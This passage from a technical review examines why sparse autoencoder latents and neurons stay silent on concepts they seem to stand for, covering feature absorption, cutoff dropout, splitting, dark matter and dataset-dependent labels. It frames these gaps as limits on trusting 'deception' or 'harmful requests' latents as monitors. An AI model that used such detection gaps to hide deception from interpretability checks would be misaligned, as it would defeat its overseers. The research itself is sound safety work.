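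Some latents also look less sensitive than they are because the token meant to activate them comes too early in the generated text. In about 30% of the texts, five or fewer tokens came before it, and latents failed more often on these texts. Eight of the latents with high interpretability scores had a sensitivity of exactly zero, and Tian and colleagues think three of them may have failed because their texts began with the activating words.

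The filters have a larger effect, in an unknown direction. They removed almost four fifths of the sampled latents, so the 6% applies only to well-labelled latents within the remaining fifth. In the widest GemmaScope SAEs, most of the removed latents were excluded because they did not fire on their own shortened snippets. These latents presumably depend on longer context. A latent for deception could too, since recognising a lie often takes more than ten preceding tokens. The test does not measure how often such latents miss.

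### Wider dictionaries

Tian and colleagues ran the same test on 29 GemmaScope SAEs of different sizes. Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 latents, and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with about a million, so the miss rate roughly doubled, from 6–8% to 13–15%. Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations better and tend to have latents that are easier to label, so choosing an SAE for those qualities could result in latents that miss more.

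The decline remained after Tian and colleagues reweighted the latents so that every SAE had the same mix of activation frequencies, so it isn't a side effect of larger dictionaries having rarer latents. It also appeared in smaller SAEs of seven designs, trained on two models, including Matryoshka SAEs, which were designed to scale better. The size of the decline is less certain, because the share of latents that failed the second filter rose from 51% in the smaller GemmaScope SAEs to 79% in the largest. The averages therefore compare about half of one dictionary with about a fifth of the other. Changing the filter's cutoff did not reverse the trend, but it can't show how the excluded latents would have scored.

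*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for images. The study matched latents to human-annotated concepts, then checked the matches by altering specific attributes. Making the dictionary larger sometimes weakened the agreement between latents and concepts.

### Similar text and the named concept

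Tian and colleagues' average sensitivity of 0.86 can't be compared directly with Anthropic's finding that its features missed most of the relevant snippets. The studies used different models and SAEs, and they measured different things. Anthropic tested whether a feature fires on text that contains the concept in its label, while Tian and colleagues tested whether it fires on text similar to the text that already activates it.

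A latent can do well on the second question and badly on the first. Suppose a latent has the label "harmful requests" but its activating examples are all requests for help with weapons. The generated texts will be about weapons too, and the latent may fire on all of them while staying silent on requests for malware. Its sensitivity to the named concept is

q × S(similar) + (1 − q) × S(other)

where q is the share of harmful requests that resemble the known examples, S(similar) is the latent's sensitivity to those, and S(other) is its sensitivity to the rest. If 30% of harmful requests resemble the examples, and the latent fires on 95% of these and 5% of the others, its sensitivity to harmful requests is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 32%. The test by Tian and colleagues would give it about 0.95.

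They acknowledge this, describing their method as measuring sensitivity as if there were a perfect explanation, precise enough to produce matching examples and no broader. This is sensible for judging an SAE, since the SAE doesn't write the label. But someone who infers that a request is harmless because a "harmful requests" latent is silent is relying on the label, so only sensitivity to the named concept matters. Even taken at face value, a sensitivity of 0.86 means that silence lowers the odds that the concept is present by a factor of at most about 7, and a sensitivity of 0.32 means a factor of at most 1.5.

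The 6% probably understates the share of well-labelled latents that are unreliable detectors of their named concepts. A latent that fails on text resembling its own activating examples will usually fail on the broader concept too, unless the concept mostly occurs in other forms that the latent detects better, but a latent that passes may still miss most of what its label covers. A test based on activating examples can't measure how much higher the true share is.

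### Measurements from 2026

Later studies have modified the test. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used paraphrases of activating text and measured sensitivities of only 0.59 to 0.65 for the rarer latents in their TopK SAEs. They attribute this decline to how many latents may fire at once, not to the width of the dictionary.

Other work starts from concepts defined independently of any latent, which is closer to what testing a detector requires. *SAE-Audit* (2026) looked for latents that could detect named attributes of clinical trials from the text of their eligibility criteria. The average F1, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, was 0.40. That is compatible with any sensitivity from 25% up, so we can infer little about misses from the average. The 28 attributes with an F1 above 0.7 are more informative, because a latent can score that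 high only if it catches more than about 54% of the trials with the attribute.

A group of latents can detect more instances of a concept than a single latent can. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) used grammatical tags from a treebank, a corpus annotated with sentence structure, as ground truth. It selected a group of latents for each part of speech and counted a detection whenever any latent in the group fired. The groups fired consistently on new words of the right category, but they also fired on words of other categories. Adding a latent to a group can never lower its sensitivity, but each addition brings more false alarms. A group that fires on nearly everything would miss almost no instances of the concept, but its firing would be very weak evidence that the concept is present.

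These scores don't show whether the model itself lacked the concept when a latent missed it. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) compares latents with a linear classifier applied to the original representation, using the Imagenette image dataset. The classifier reached an F1 of about 0.998, while the best combinations of latents reached 0.90 for a TopK SAE and 0.75 for a ReLU SAE. The comparison favours the classifier because it was trained and scored on the same labelled images. Even so, the representation contained information that a linear classifier could use, and the latents recovered only part of it.

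## Why a feature stays silent when its concept is present

A feature can miss a concept because its label is wrong, but accurately labelled features also miss concepts, for several reasons. In most of these cases the concept can still be read from the model's activations, and sometimes the model is using it. Counting misses does not show which cause is responsible, so each needs its own check.

### Feature absorption

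Every elephant is an animal, so a token about an elephant carries both concepts. Suppose a model represents "animal" and "elephant" with two perpendicular unit vectors, a and e. Ignoring everything else the token represents, its activation vector is a + e. An SAE with one latent for each concept could reconstruct this vector by activating both latents at 1, for a total L1 penalty of 2.

The elephant latent can reconstruct the whole vector by itself, with a lower sparsity penalty, if it points along a + e. The sum has length √2 and each latent's direction must have length one, so the latent needs an activation of √2, or about 1.41.

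| Token | Separate latents | Elephant latent along a + e |
|---|---|---|
| Another animal | animal 1 (penalty 1) | animal 1 (penalty 1) |
| An elephant | animal 1, elephant 1 (penalty 2) | animal 0, elephant 1.41 (penalty 1.41) |

Both solutions reconstruct the activations perfectly, so training favours the one with the lower penalty. The animal latent stays silent on elephants if its encoder weights are a − e, because their dot product is 1 with a but 0 with a + e. Its activating examples would then include cats, dogs and horses, and nothing in them would show that the latent misses elephants.

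Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this effect *feature absorption*. They prove a more general version, in which the elephant latent takes on only a share δ of the animal direction. Reconstruction is perfect for every δ between 0 and 1. With directions of length one, the penalty on an elephant token is

(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

This falls continuously from 2 to 1.41 as δ rises, so even a small step towards absorption lowers it. (Their formula is 2 − δ, because they don't fix the length of the directions.) Other sparsity rules reward absorption too. An L0 penalty counts one active latent instead of two, and in a TopK SAE the silent latent frees a slot for another.

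The proof compares possible solutions but doesn't show that training finds them. To test that, Chanin and colleagues trained small SAEs on artificial data built from four known directions. When the four occurred independently, the SAE recovered each of them. The researchers then made one direction appear only together with a second, more general one, without changing the first direction's overall frequency of 5%. The latent for the general direction went silent whenever the specific one was present. Since nothing else in the data had changed, this hierarchy was enough to cause absorption.

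Absorption can also be partial. With the general direction varying in strength, its latent fired at 1.00 when the direction appeared alone but at only 0.22 when the specific direction was also present. The latent went silent if the general direction's strength dropped to 0.75. In a JumpReLU SAE, any threshold above 0.22 would also silence the weaker activation.

### Absorption in language models

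To look for absorption in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues used the first letter of a word as their concept, because the correct answer is known for every input. They prompted Google's Gemma-2-2B with a few words and their first letters, followed by a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at the word's token, then found the GemmaScope latents that best matched each probe, but no SAE's latents did as well as the probes.

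One latent looked like a good detector of words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it was silent on "short". A probe could still detect the S from that token's activations, and the model could spell the word. A different latent, which responds to variants of "short", fired instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the first latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

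Chanin and colleagues then checked whether the model relied on this contribution. When they set the "short" latent to zero, the model's score for S fell sharply relative to the other letters. Setting the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect when they first removed the "starts with S" component from its direction. The model was therefore using the concept on a token where the concept's latent was silent.

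To measure how common this is, they defined an *absorption rate*:

absorption rate = (words with detected absorption) / (words the probe classifies correctly)

A word counts as absorbed if the probe classifies it correctly, all the main latents for its letter are silent, and one other latent has the largest effect on the model's answer. That effect must exceed the next largest by at least 1.0 on the scale of the model's raw scores, and the latent's direction must have a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe's. Chanin and colleagues chose these thresholds by inspecting examples and say that a range of values gives similar results.

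Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. The rate varied widely between letters and was higher in wider dictionaries and in SAEs with fewer active latents per token. These rates are probably too low, because the test doesn't count cases where the main latent still fires weakly or where several latents share the absorbed direction. But the measured rates don't account for every miss, and Chanin and colleagues present absorption as only a partial explanation for low sensitivity.

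Absorption makes a latent's misses systematic, which its average sensitivity doesn't show. *SAEBench* gives the example of a "starts with S" latent that fires on 95% of the right tokens and fails on an arbitrary 5%. At that sensitivity, silence could lower the odds that the concept is present by a factor of up to 20. But if "short" is in the missing 5%, the latent is silent on "short" every time, so its silence there is no evidence that the concept is absent. Similarly, a deception latent with high average sensitivity could miss every case of tax fraud because a more specific tax fraud latent had absorbed them.

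### Measuring absorption without ablation

The ablation step limited the test to layers 0–17 of Gemma-2-2B, and it is slow. *SAEBench* drops it, as Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, explain, and instead measures how much each latent contributes to the probe's direction. Chanin and colleagues had suggested this alternative in an appendix. If p is the probe's direction and h the activation vector, latent i contributes the share

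fᵢ(dᵢ · p) / (h · p)

A concept has been absorbed if the main latent's share is too small and other latents make up the difference. In a simple example from *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026), the main latent misses 3 of 10 words starting with S and other latents fully compensate, so the absorption score is 30%.

This measure works at every layer and can detect partial absorption and absorption by several latents at once. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a rule that counts up to three absorbing latents. It separately reports "full" absorption, when the main latents are essentially at zero and a single other latent supplies at least 40% of the probe's direction. Without ablation, the score shows only that the letter can be read from other latents, not that the model uses it.

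Most of this evidence concerns spelling. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* extends the test to families of related concepts, but nobody can list every instance of deception as they can list words starting with S. The argument that a deception latent would have similar gaps therefore rests on the derivation, which applies to any concept that includes more specific ones.

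Anyone with a probe for the concept can test for absorption by collecting inputs on which the probe detects the concept but the latent is silent, then checking which other latents supply the probe's direction on those inputs. If the same specific latent keeps appearing, absorption is the likely cause.

### Matryoshka SAEs

The obvious remedies, such as a narrower dictionary or more active latents, reduce absorption without removing it. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the training loss instead. A Matryoshka SAE contains a series of nested dictionaries, and each must reconstruct the activations without help from the latents outside it:

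Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents, and the sum runs over the chosen dictionary sizes. Suppose the smallest dictionary has a latent for "animal" but none for "elephant". If the animal latent were silent on elephants, the smallest dictionary would reconstruct those tokens badly, and the loss would rise. Training therefore pushes the animal latent to fire on elephants, even though a larger dictionary has an elephant latent.

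On artificial data like that used by Chanin and colleagues, a standard SAE showed absorption and a Matryoshka SAE did not. Bussmann and colleagues also found absorption in standard SAEs for a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one latent fired on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which now had its own latent.

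*SAEBench* compared seven SAE designs on Gemma-2-2B, and Matryoshka SAEs had the best absorption scores but slightly worse reconstruction. Their nested loss protects a general latent from absorption only if that latent first appears in a smaller dictionary than the specific latent that would absorb it. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, add that Matryoshka latents can still be redundant and can differ between training runs. Matryoshka SAEs also showed the decline in sensitivity with width that Tian and colleagues measured, so either some absorption remains or wider dictionaries cause misses in other ways.

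### Other uses of the word "absorption"

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" in nearly the opposite sense. There, a parent concept such as "fruit" absorbs its children, "apple", "banana" and "pear", when the SAE represents them all by one shared direction, so the general latent fires and the specific latents are missing.

They derive when this is the cheaper solution under an L0 penalty. Suppose k children are present at once, and each differs from the shared direction by a component of length α. Separate latents reconstruct the activations exactly at a cost of λk. A single parent latent costs λ but leaves a squared error of α²k. The parent is cheaper when

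λ > α²k / (k − 1)

For one child, the parent latent is never better than the child's own, because it uses the same number of latents and reconstructs worse. The formula therefore does not apply to the elephant example, where the SAE can use either one latent or two for a single animal. Zhang and colleagues themselves distinguish their sense from Chanin's.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* defines absorption more broadly, as any case where a parent's feature is silent on part of a child concept. This definition doesn't require another latent to compensate, so it would also cover misses with unrelated causes. An absorption rate therefore can't be interpreted without knowing which definition was used.

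### Activations near the cutoff

A latent can also go silent because its pre-activation is slightly too low to pass the SAE's activation rule. Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in TopK SAEs when a text's wording changes but its meaning doesn't. They had GPT-4o paraphrase texts, reviewed the paraphrases by hand, and counted how often a latent that was active on the original stayed active on the paraphrase. They focused on rare latents, defined as those active on 0.5% to 5% of activation vectors.

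They trained SAEs on GPT-2 with three dictionary widths and three values of k, the number of latents that TopK keeps, in every combination:

| Latents kept (k) | Sensitivity of rare latents |
|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 |
| 64 | 0.591 |
| 128 | 0.497 |

Quadrupling the width changed average sensitivity by at most two percentage points. Reconstruction improved as k rose, and the squared error fell from 1.35 to 0.89 in the widest dictionary. Choosing an SAE by its reconstruction would therefore have selected the one with the least stable rare latents.

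Keeping more latents makes them less reliable. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the cutoff, which a larger k moves down to where many latents have similar scores. The last latent kept and the first one rejected were within 0.01 of each other on 10% of texts at k = 32 and on 54% at k = 128. A small change in wording can reorder latents whose scores are this close.

A latent's *active margin* is its score minus the cutoff. In the group of activations closest to the cutoff, 94.1% dropped out when the text was paraphrased, compared with 0.6% in the group farthest from it. Huang and colleagues also report an AUROC of 0.728, meaning that in about 73% of random pairs of one activation that dropped out and one that survived, the one that dropped out had the smaller margin. At six other layers, the AUROC was between 0.747 and 0.850. The dropout rates by group imply an AUROC of about 0.90, so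 the two results evidently come from different sets of activations. Either way, the margin is a useful but far from perfect predictor of dropout.

This explanation calls for caution for two reasons. First, a latent that is weakly active on the original text at k = 128 can be one that would have been silent on both versions at k = 32. Weak activations drop out most often, so including more of them in the test may account for part of the fall from 0.645 to 0.497. Second, at large k the lowest score kept is often negative, and ReLU sets it to zero. In those cases a latent goes silent because its own score fell below zero, whatever the other latents' scores. Evidence from a different kind of SAE supports the more general conclusion that weak activations are fragile. In a public JumpReLU SAE for Gemma 2, paraphrasing silenced 62% of the activations nearest the threshold and 1.5% of those farthest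 from it.

Huang and colleagues also averaged the activations over all the tokens in a text before applying the SAE. People usually apply SAEs one token at a time, so the exact rates may differ in ordinary use.

### Repairing the cutoff

Forcing a wider gap at the cutoff did not help. It halved the share of texts with near ties, but it roughly quadrupled reconstruction error and made rare latents even less sensitive. Huang and colleagues had more success with an extra training loss term that compares each latent active on the original with the latents just below the cutoff on the paraphrase. The loss increases if the latent from the original doesn't score higher than those below the cutoff.

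On 856 texts not used to design the method, this raised the sensitivity of rare latents from 0.467 to 0.555, a gain of 8.83 percentage points, with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. The gain was only 1.7 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and sensitivity fell by 0.8 points in Gemma 2 9B.

Some of the gain seems to come from latents firing more readily on any text. In a separate comparison, the repair raised the share of latents that stayed active on the correct paraphrase from 0.690 to 0.755, but it also raised the share active on a paraphrase of an unrelated text from 0.452 to 0.507. The difference between the two shares hardly changed, so latents were silent less often, but their firing was not much more specific to the meaning of the text.

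The number of active latents therefore involves a tradeoff, since absorption is worse when few latents can fire and paraphrase dropout, at least in these experiments, is worse when many can. Checking a latent's pre-activation, its value before the SAE applies the cutoff, can help show whether the cutoff explains a particular silence. If that value is just below the cutoff and the latent fires on some paraphrases of the same text, the silence is mostly due to where the cutoff lies.

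### Splitting and combination

As dictionaries get wider, a latent for a broad concept may split into several narrower ones. Researchers call this *feature splitting*. In an example from Bussmann and colleagues, a punctuation latent splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks. Each new latent is silent on most punctuation, and none represents punctuation in general. The "punctuation" direction remains only as a component of each new latent's direction.

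Splitting divides a concept among several narrower latents that together cover it, and people can often name what each one represents. Absorption instead leaves a general latent that fails to fire on some instances of the concept. In one GemmaScope SAE, Chanin and colleagues found separate latents for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and a capital "L". Either one alone would miss many words that start with the letter, but a researcher who knew about both could combine them.

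To detect splitting, researchers trained a probe on the single best latent, then on the best two, and so on. They counted a split when adding a latent raised F1 by more than 0.03. For the letter L, the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08, and each later one raised it by less than 0.01. For N, there was no such jump. This check needs labelled examples of the whole concept.

A related problem affects independent concepts that often occur together. Instead of learning separate latents for "red" and "triangle", an SAE may learn one for "red triangle", so that only one latent is active instead of two when both concepts are present. The "red" latent can then be silent on red triangles. Looking for latents that fire on the concept combined with something else would reveal this.

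### Concepts that are not a single direction

An SAE latent has one direction and can vary only in strength, but some concepts take more than one direction to represent. The days of the week, for example, can lie around a circle in a model's activations. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained ReLU SAEs on points from a circle. When the SAEs had more latents, each latent fired on a smaller arc, and the loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of latents. A latent that covers one arc is silent on the rest of the circle, so it will miss most instances of the whole concept. The arcs need not correspond to anything a person would name.

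Such tiling could also take latents away from other concepts. Michaud and colleagues treat SAE training as a problem of dividing a fixed number of latents among concepts so as to minimise

Σᵢ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ)

where pᵢ is how often concept i occurs and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss on it with nᵢ latents. If every concept needs just one latent, the best use of N latents is to cover the N most common concepts. If a common concept keeps benefiting from extra latents, it can be better to give it thousands more than to cover rare ones. In a simulation with one such concept, an SAE with 100 million latents learned only 3 million concepts.

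Whether real SAEs behave this way is an open question because it depends on how frequent a model's concepts are and what shapes they have, which are both unknown. When Michaud and colleagues let points vary in their distance from the centre, which may be more realistic, their SAEs soon stopped benefiting from extra latents and did not tile the shape.

Tiling is fairly easy to look for when the concept has a known order. A plot of each latent's activation against the day of the week or the date would show a series of latents, each active over a short stretch. Neighbouring latents should also have nearly parallel decoder directions.

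Concepts with other shapes may be impossible for a latent to isolate. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* that each activation rule suits some arrangements of concepts better than others. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires on everything to one side of a flat boundary. If a concept lies in the middle of a cloud of other activations, no flat boundary separates it, so the latent must either miss part of the concept or fire on many of the other activations. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs both had low F1 scores on artificial clusters of this kind. TopK SAEs have trouble when concepts need different numbers of latents, since k is the same for every token.

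A linear probe would fail here for the same reason as the latent, so its failure is not independent evidence that the concept is absent. A nonlinear probe is a better check. Hindupur and colleagues also built an SAE whose latents respond to the distance from a learned point, and it recovered concepts that the standard designs missed.

### Concepts the dictionary never learned

Sometimes no latent in the dictionary corresponds to the concept. A researcher will then probably choose the closest latent, which will be silent on many inputs where the concept is present. If SAEs learn concepts roughly in order of frequency, as the simplest version of the model from Michaud and colleagues predicts, rare concepts are the most likely to be missing.

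Whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct ends up in its error, x − x̂, which researchers call dark matter. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found that a linear function of the original activations predicted about half of the error vector and over 90% of its size. Larger SAEs had less error overall, but they mostly reconstructed poorly the same contexts that smaller ones did.

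The error could also arise because the encoder fails to activate the right latents, even though the dictionary contains them. Engels and colleagues tested a method that searches for better activations each time the SAE runs, instead of relying on the encoder. It only very slightly reduced the part of the error that a linear function could not predict, so the encoder doesn't seem to be the main cause of that part.

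To check whether an SAE has lost a concept, a researcher can train one probe on the original activations and another on the SAE's reconstructions. If only the first probe can detect the concept, the SAE has lost it, and no latent or combination of latents is a reliable linear detector. Because the size of the reconstruction error is predictable, the researcher can also flag tokens where the reconstruction is poor and give less weight to a feature's silence there.

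### The wrong layer or token

A latent only describes the activations at one layer and one token, and the concept may be represented at another layer or token. Chanin and colleagues encountered this problem in the first-letter task. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, attention copies the letter from the word's own token to the end of the prompt at around layer 18. A latent at the end of the prompt would therefore be silent about the letter in earlier layers, even though the model later uses it.

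In late layers, researchers could make the opposite mistake and assume the model still uses the letter at the word's token because it is readable there. After the transfer, the letter may still be readable, but changing the activations at that token has little effect on the answer, so the original absorption test stops at layer 17. Chanin and colleagues expect absorption to continue in later layers, but they can't show with their method that the model is still using the absorbed information.

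A feature can fire on one token but not on the next, as the Arabic script feature does when a character is split across tokens. Counting the concept as detected if the feature fires anywhere in the passage avoids such misses, but it doesn't help if the SAE is at the wrong layer.

Running a probe at every layer and token shows where the concept is readable. Activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another, shows where the model uses it. Chanin and colleagues used patching to locate the transfer around layer 18. A latent's silence is evidence that the concept is absent only if the latent reads from a layer and token where the concept would be readable if present.

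## Labels that fail: units with several meanings and readings that change with the dataset

Absorption, cutoffs and the wrong layer make a feature miss a concept it does stand for. Other labels name a concept the feature never stood for, so its silence carries no information about that concept. For example, a neuron labeled "songs" might fire on 1% of passages whether or not they discuss songs. It would be silent on 99% of both kinds of passage, giving silence a likelihood ratio of 0.99/0.99, or 1, so silence wouldn't change the odds that a passage discusses songs.

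A neuron can appear to detect songs in one collection of text and something quite different in another, so a researcher who looks at only one collection could unknowingly choose a neuron with several meanings as a song detector.

### Three readings of one neuron

Researchers often use BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, to turn sentences into vectors. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran it on 624,712 sentences from four corpora: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages prepared for question answering, a random sample of Wikipedia, and novels. For each sentence, they took the final-layer vector of a special token that represents the whole sentence. They call the vector's 768 coordinates neurons.

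On Quora, the sentences with the highest values for neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. In the question-answering passages, they described events and opened with a date, such as talks about a football stadium in June 2006. In the novels, they described characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket and a coat. Each set suggests a plausible label, and someone with only one corpus would have had little reason to doubt it.

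To find out how common this is, Bolukbasi and colleagues gave annotators sets of ten sentences and asked whether each set shared a pattern. Each set contained the top sentences for a randomly chosen neuron, the top sentences for a random direction in the same space, or sentences drawn at random. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which corpus it came from but not whether its sentences were top-ranked or random.

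| How the ten sentences were chosen | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Highest values for a neuron | 20 of 25 (80%) | 8% |
| Highest values for a random direction | 27 of 33 (82%) | 18% |
| At random | 4 of 29 (14%) | 38% |

Random directions looked as meaningful as neurons, so a clear pattern among a direction's top sentences is poor evidence that BERT uses that direction for anything. Automatic scoring has a similar weakness. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that SAE label scores often fail to separate trained models from models with random weights.

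The patterns also changed with the corpus. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora. This average is rough because the counts for the individual corpora add up to 25, which suggests that the study counted each neuron-corpus pair once and covered fewer than 25 different neurons.

### Why the pattern changed

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion to the corpora, the geometry of BERT's vectors and the annotators. A linear classifier identified a sentence's corpus from its vector with high accuracy, so each corpus occupies its own region of the space. The Quora sentences farthest along a direction therefore come from a different region than the farthest sentences from the novels, and the two sets needn't have anything in common.

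That explains why the patterns differ, and the geometry of BERT's embedding space helps explain why they appear at all. BERT places similar sentences near each other, and the ten sentences farthest along a direction often come from the same neighbourhood, so they resemble each other whatever the direction stands for. The researchers compared the distances among the top sentences with the distances from each top sentence to its nearest neighbours. The two sets of distances overlapped more for directions that annotators found meaningful (an average score of 0.026) than for the others (0.010). Both scores are low on a scale from 0 to 1. Neighbourhoods play a part, but the test doesn't show how much of the pattern they explain.

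Annotators also varied widely in how many patterns they saw, from 0.56 to 1.6 per direction. A few odd sentences recurred often. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten for 56 neurons, and the most unusual 1% of Quora sentences filled 48% of all top-ten places. These outliers don't account for the illusion, which persisted after the researchers removed the most unusual 10%.

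The paper distinguishes three ways for BERT to represent a concept. A *global* concept becomes more common as one moves along some direction from any starting point. A *dataset-level* concept does so only in the region that one corpus occupies. A *local* concept is a cluster with no direction of its own. To look for the first two, the researchers sorted sentences into five groups by a neuron's value and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. In any single corpus, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It happened in all four corpora for only 1.9% of pairs. Chance would produce that in fewer than one in ten million pairs, so BERT does have global directions, but most apparent directions in one corpus do not hold in the others.

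Low values of a neuron can be evidence that a global concept is absent, whatever the text. For a dataset-level concept, they are evidence only on text like the corpus that suggested the label. For a local concept, they show only that the sentence lies elsewhere in the space, where other sentences about the same subject may well lie too.

Even the cutoff between firing and silence may not transfer from one dataset to another. For 62% of the comparisons between two corpora, the neuron's ten highest values in one corpus were all above its ten highest values in the other. With a cutoff between the two ranges, the neuron would fire on the first corpus and stay silent on every sentence of the second, including any that contain the concept. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. If a feature will serve as a detector, one of those datasets should contain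 the kind of text in which people will take its silence to mean that the concept is absent.

### Polysemanticity and superposition

Changing the corpus can reveal a second meaning that a unit already had. A well-known polysemantic neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Bricken and colleagues mention a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Anyone who studied that neuron on a corpus without Korean would not discover that it responds to Korean.

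The leading explanation is *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving them directions that are nearly, but not exactly, perpendicular. In the simplest case, a model with two neurons represents three concepts by unit vectors 120 degrees apart:

a = (1, 0),  b = (−½, √3/2),  c = (−½, −√3/2)

The dot product of any two of the three directions is −½. If only a is present, at strength 1, reading along the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½, and a ReLU turns the negative numbers into zeros, which leaves the right answer. But if a and b are both present, the activations are (½, √3/2), and reading along either concept's direction gives only ½. A detector with a threshold of 0.6 would miss both concepts. If each concept occurs independently on 1% of tokens, a given pair occurs together on only 0.01% of them, so a network that represents many rare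 concepts this way may lose little.

Each neuron in this example responds to more than one concept, because b and c affect both coordinates. But neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. For example, two concepts in two dimensions could lie along the perpendicular directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. Both neurons would then respond to both concepts, but reading along those directions would recover each concept with no interference. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes this case and two others, in which a network represents features nonlinearly or composes a representation without separate features. Finding a polysemantic neuron therefore doesn't establish that the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions.

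When a neuron responds to several concepts, its silence can still be strong evidence that any one of them is absent. For example, a neuron might fire on 90% of cat pictures, 90% of car pictures and nothing else, where cats and cars each appear in 5% of pictures and never together. As a cat detector it has a precision of only 50%, because half its firings are on cars. But its silence divides the odds of a cat by about 9.5, compared with 10 for a neuron that fires on the same cats and ignores cars. Polysemanticity makes firing ambiguous without causing misses. Misses occur because a network spreads one concept over many neurons, and each neuron responds to only some of the concept's occurrences.

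### The case for neurons in 2026

Bricken and colleagues turned to SAEs partly because the neurons of their one-layer model were so hard to interpret. The median neuron scored 0 on their interpretability scale of 0 to 14. Superposition, the idea that neural networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, is still a mainstream view. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) write in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* that "ample evidence" suggests it occurs. In 2026, however, several groups argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early.

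Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier studies comparing SAEs with neurons used the wrong values. Those studies used the feed-forward block's output, in which the second table of weights has already mixed the neurons together. When Arora, Wu and colleagues used the neurons' own values, they needed about a hundredth as many units to reproduce how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. With a better method of choosing neurons, about 200 were nearly enough, so reproducing the behaviour took no more neurons than SAE latents.

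They suggest that individual neurons have a special status, which the coordinates of the mixed output lack, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. The BERT "neurons" were coordinates of a layer's final output, which may be one reason they looked no more meaningful than random directions. The BERT result is therefore a stronger reason to be cautious about interpreting top examples than to doubt the neurons now in dispute.

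Arora and colleagues also traced the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas through neurons. They found 257 neurons that contributed strongly to the answer, but their account covered only the 23 they picked out as having particularly meaningful descriptions. One neuron that helped to represent Dallas had a description mainly about Houston, so someone who trusted the description would expect the neuron to be silent on Dallas.

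In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* made the broader claim that most neurons have one main job. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find the evidence first used to argue for superposition. That evidence was a car feature in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. The essay calls this interpretation mistaken because no later neuron reads that combination. It attributes InceptionV1's muddled last layer to the model's architecture. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

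Cammarata treats the positive and negative values of each neuron in the language model Qwen3-32B as two separate *poles*. In preliminary audits, about 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related ones, and 2–4% remained unexplained. These shares depend on how weak an activation can be and still be included in the audit, and on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron activates strongly on text about the Titanic, but its weaker activations include text about other voyages and steam engines.

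Cammarata's essay explains many apparent mixtures of meanings as *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron comes to respond to related things during training. In one example, a neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". This history explains the combination, but a label based on any one stage would still be wrong about the others.

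If the 90% figure is right, a neuron's firing usually has one interpretation. That is a claim about precision, and it doesn't imply that one neuron covers each concept. Cammarata describes how a single car neuron in a small network becomes many neurons for specific cars in a larger one. Each of these neurons can have one clear meaning and still be silent on most cars, just as a wider SAE splits a broad concept across several latents.

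### Whether random text is a hard enough test

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests whether descriptions of neurons predict when they fire. AI agents ran experiments on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and described each one in plain language. Given a description, a second model predicted with 95% accuracy "vs random text" whether the neuron would fire on a passage.

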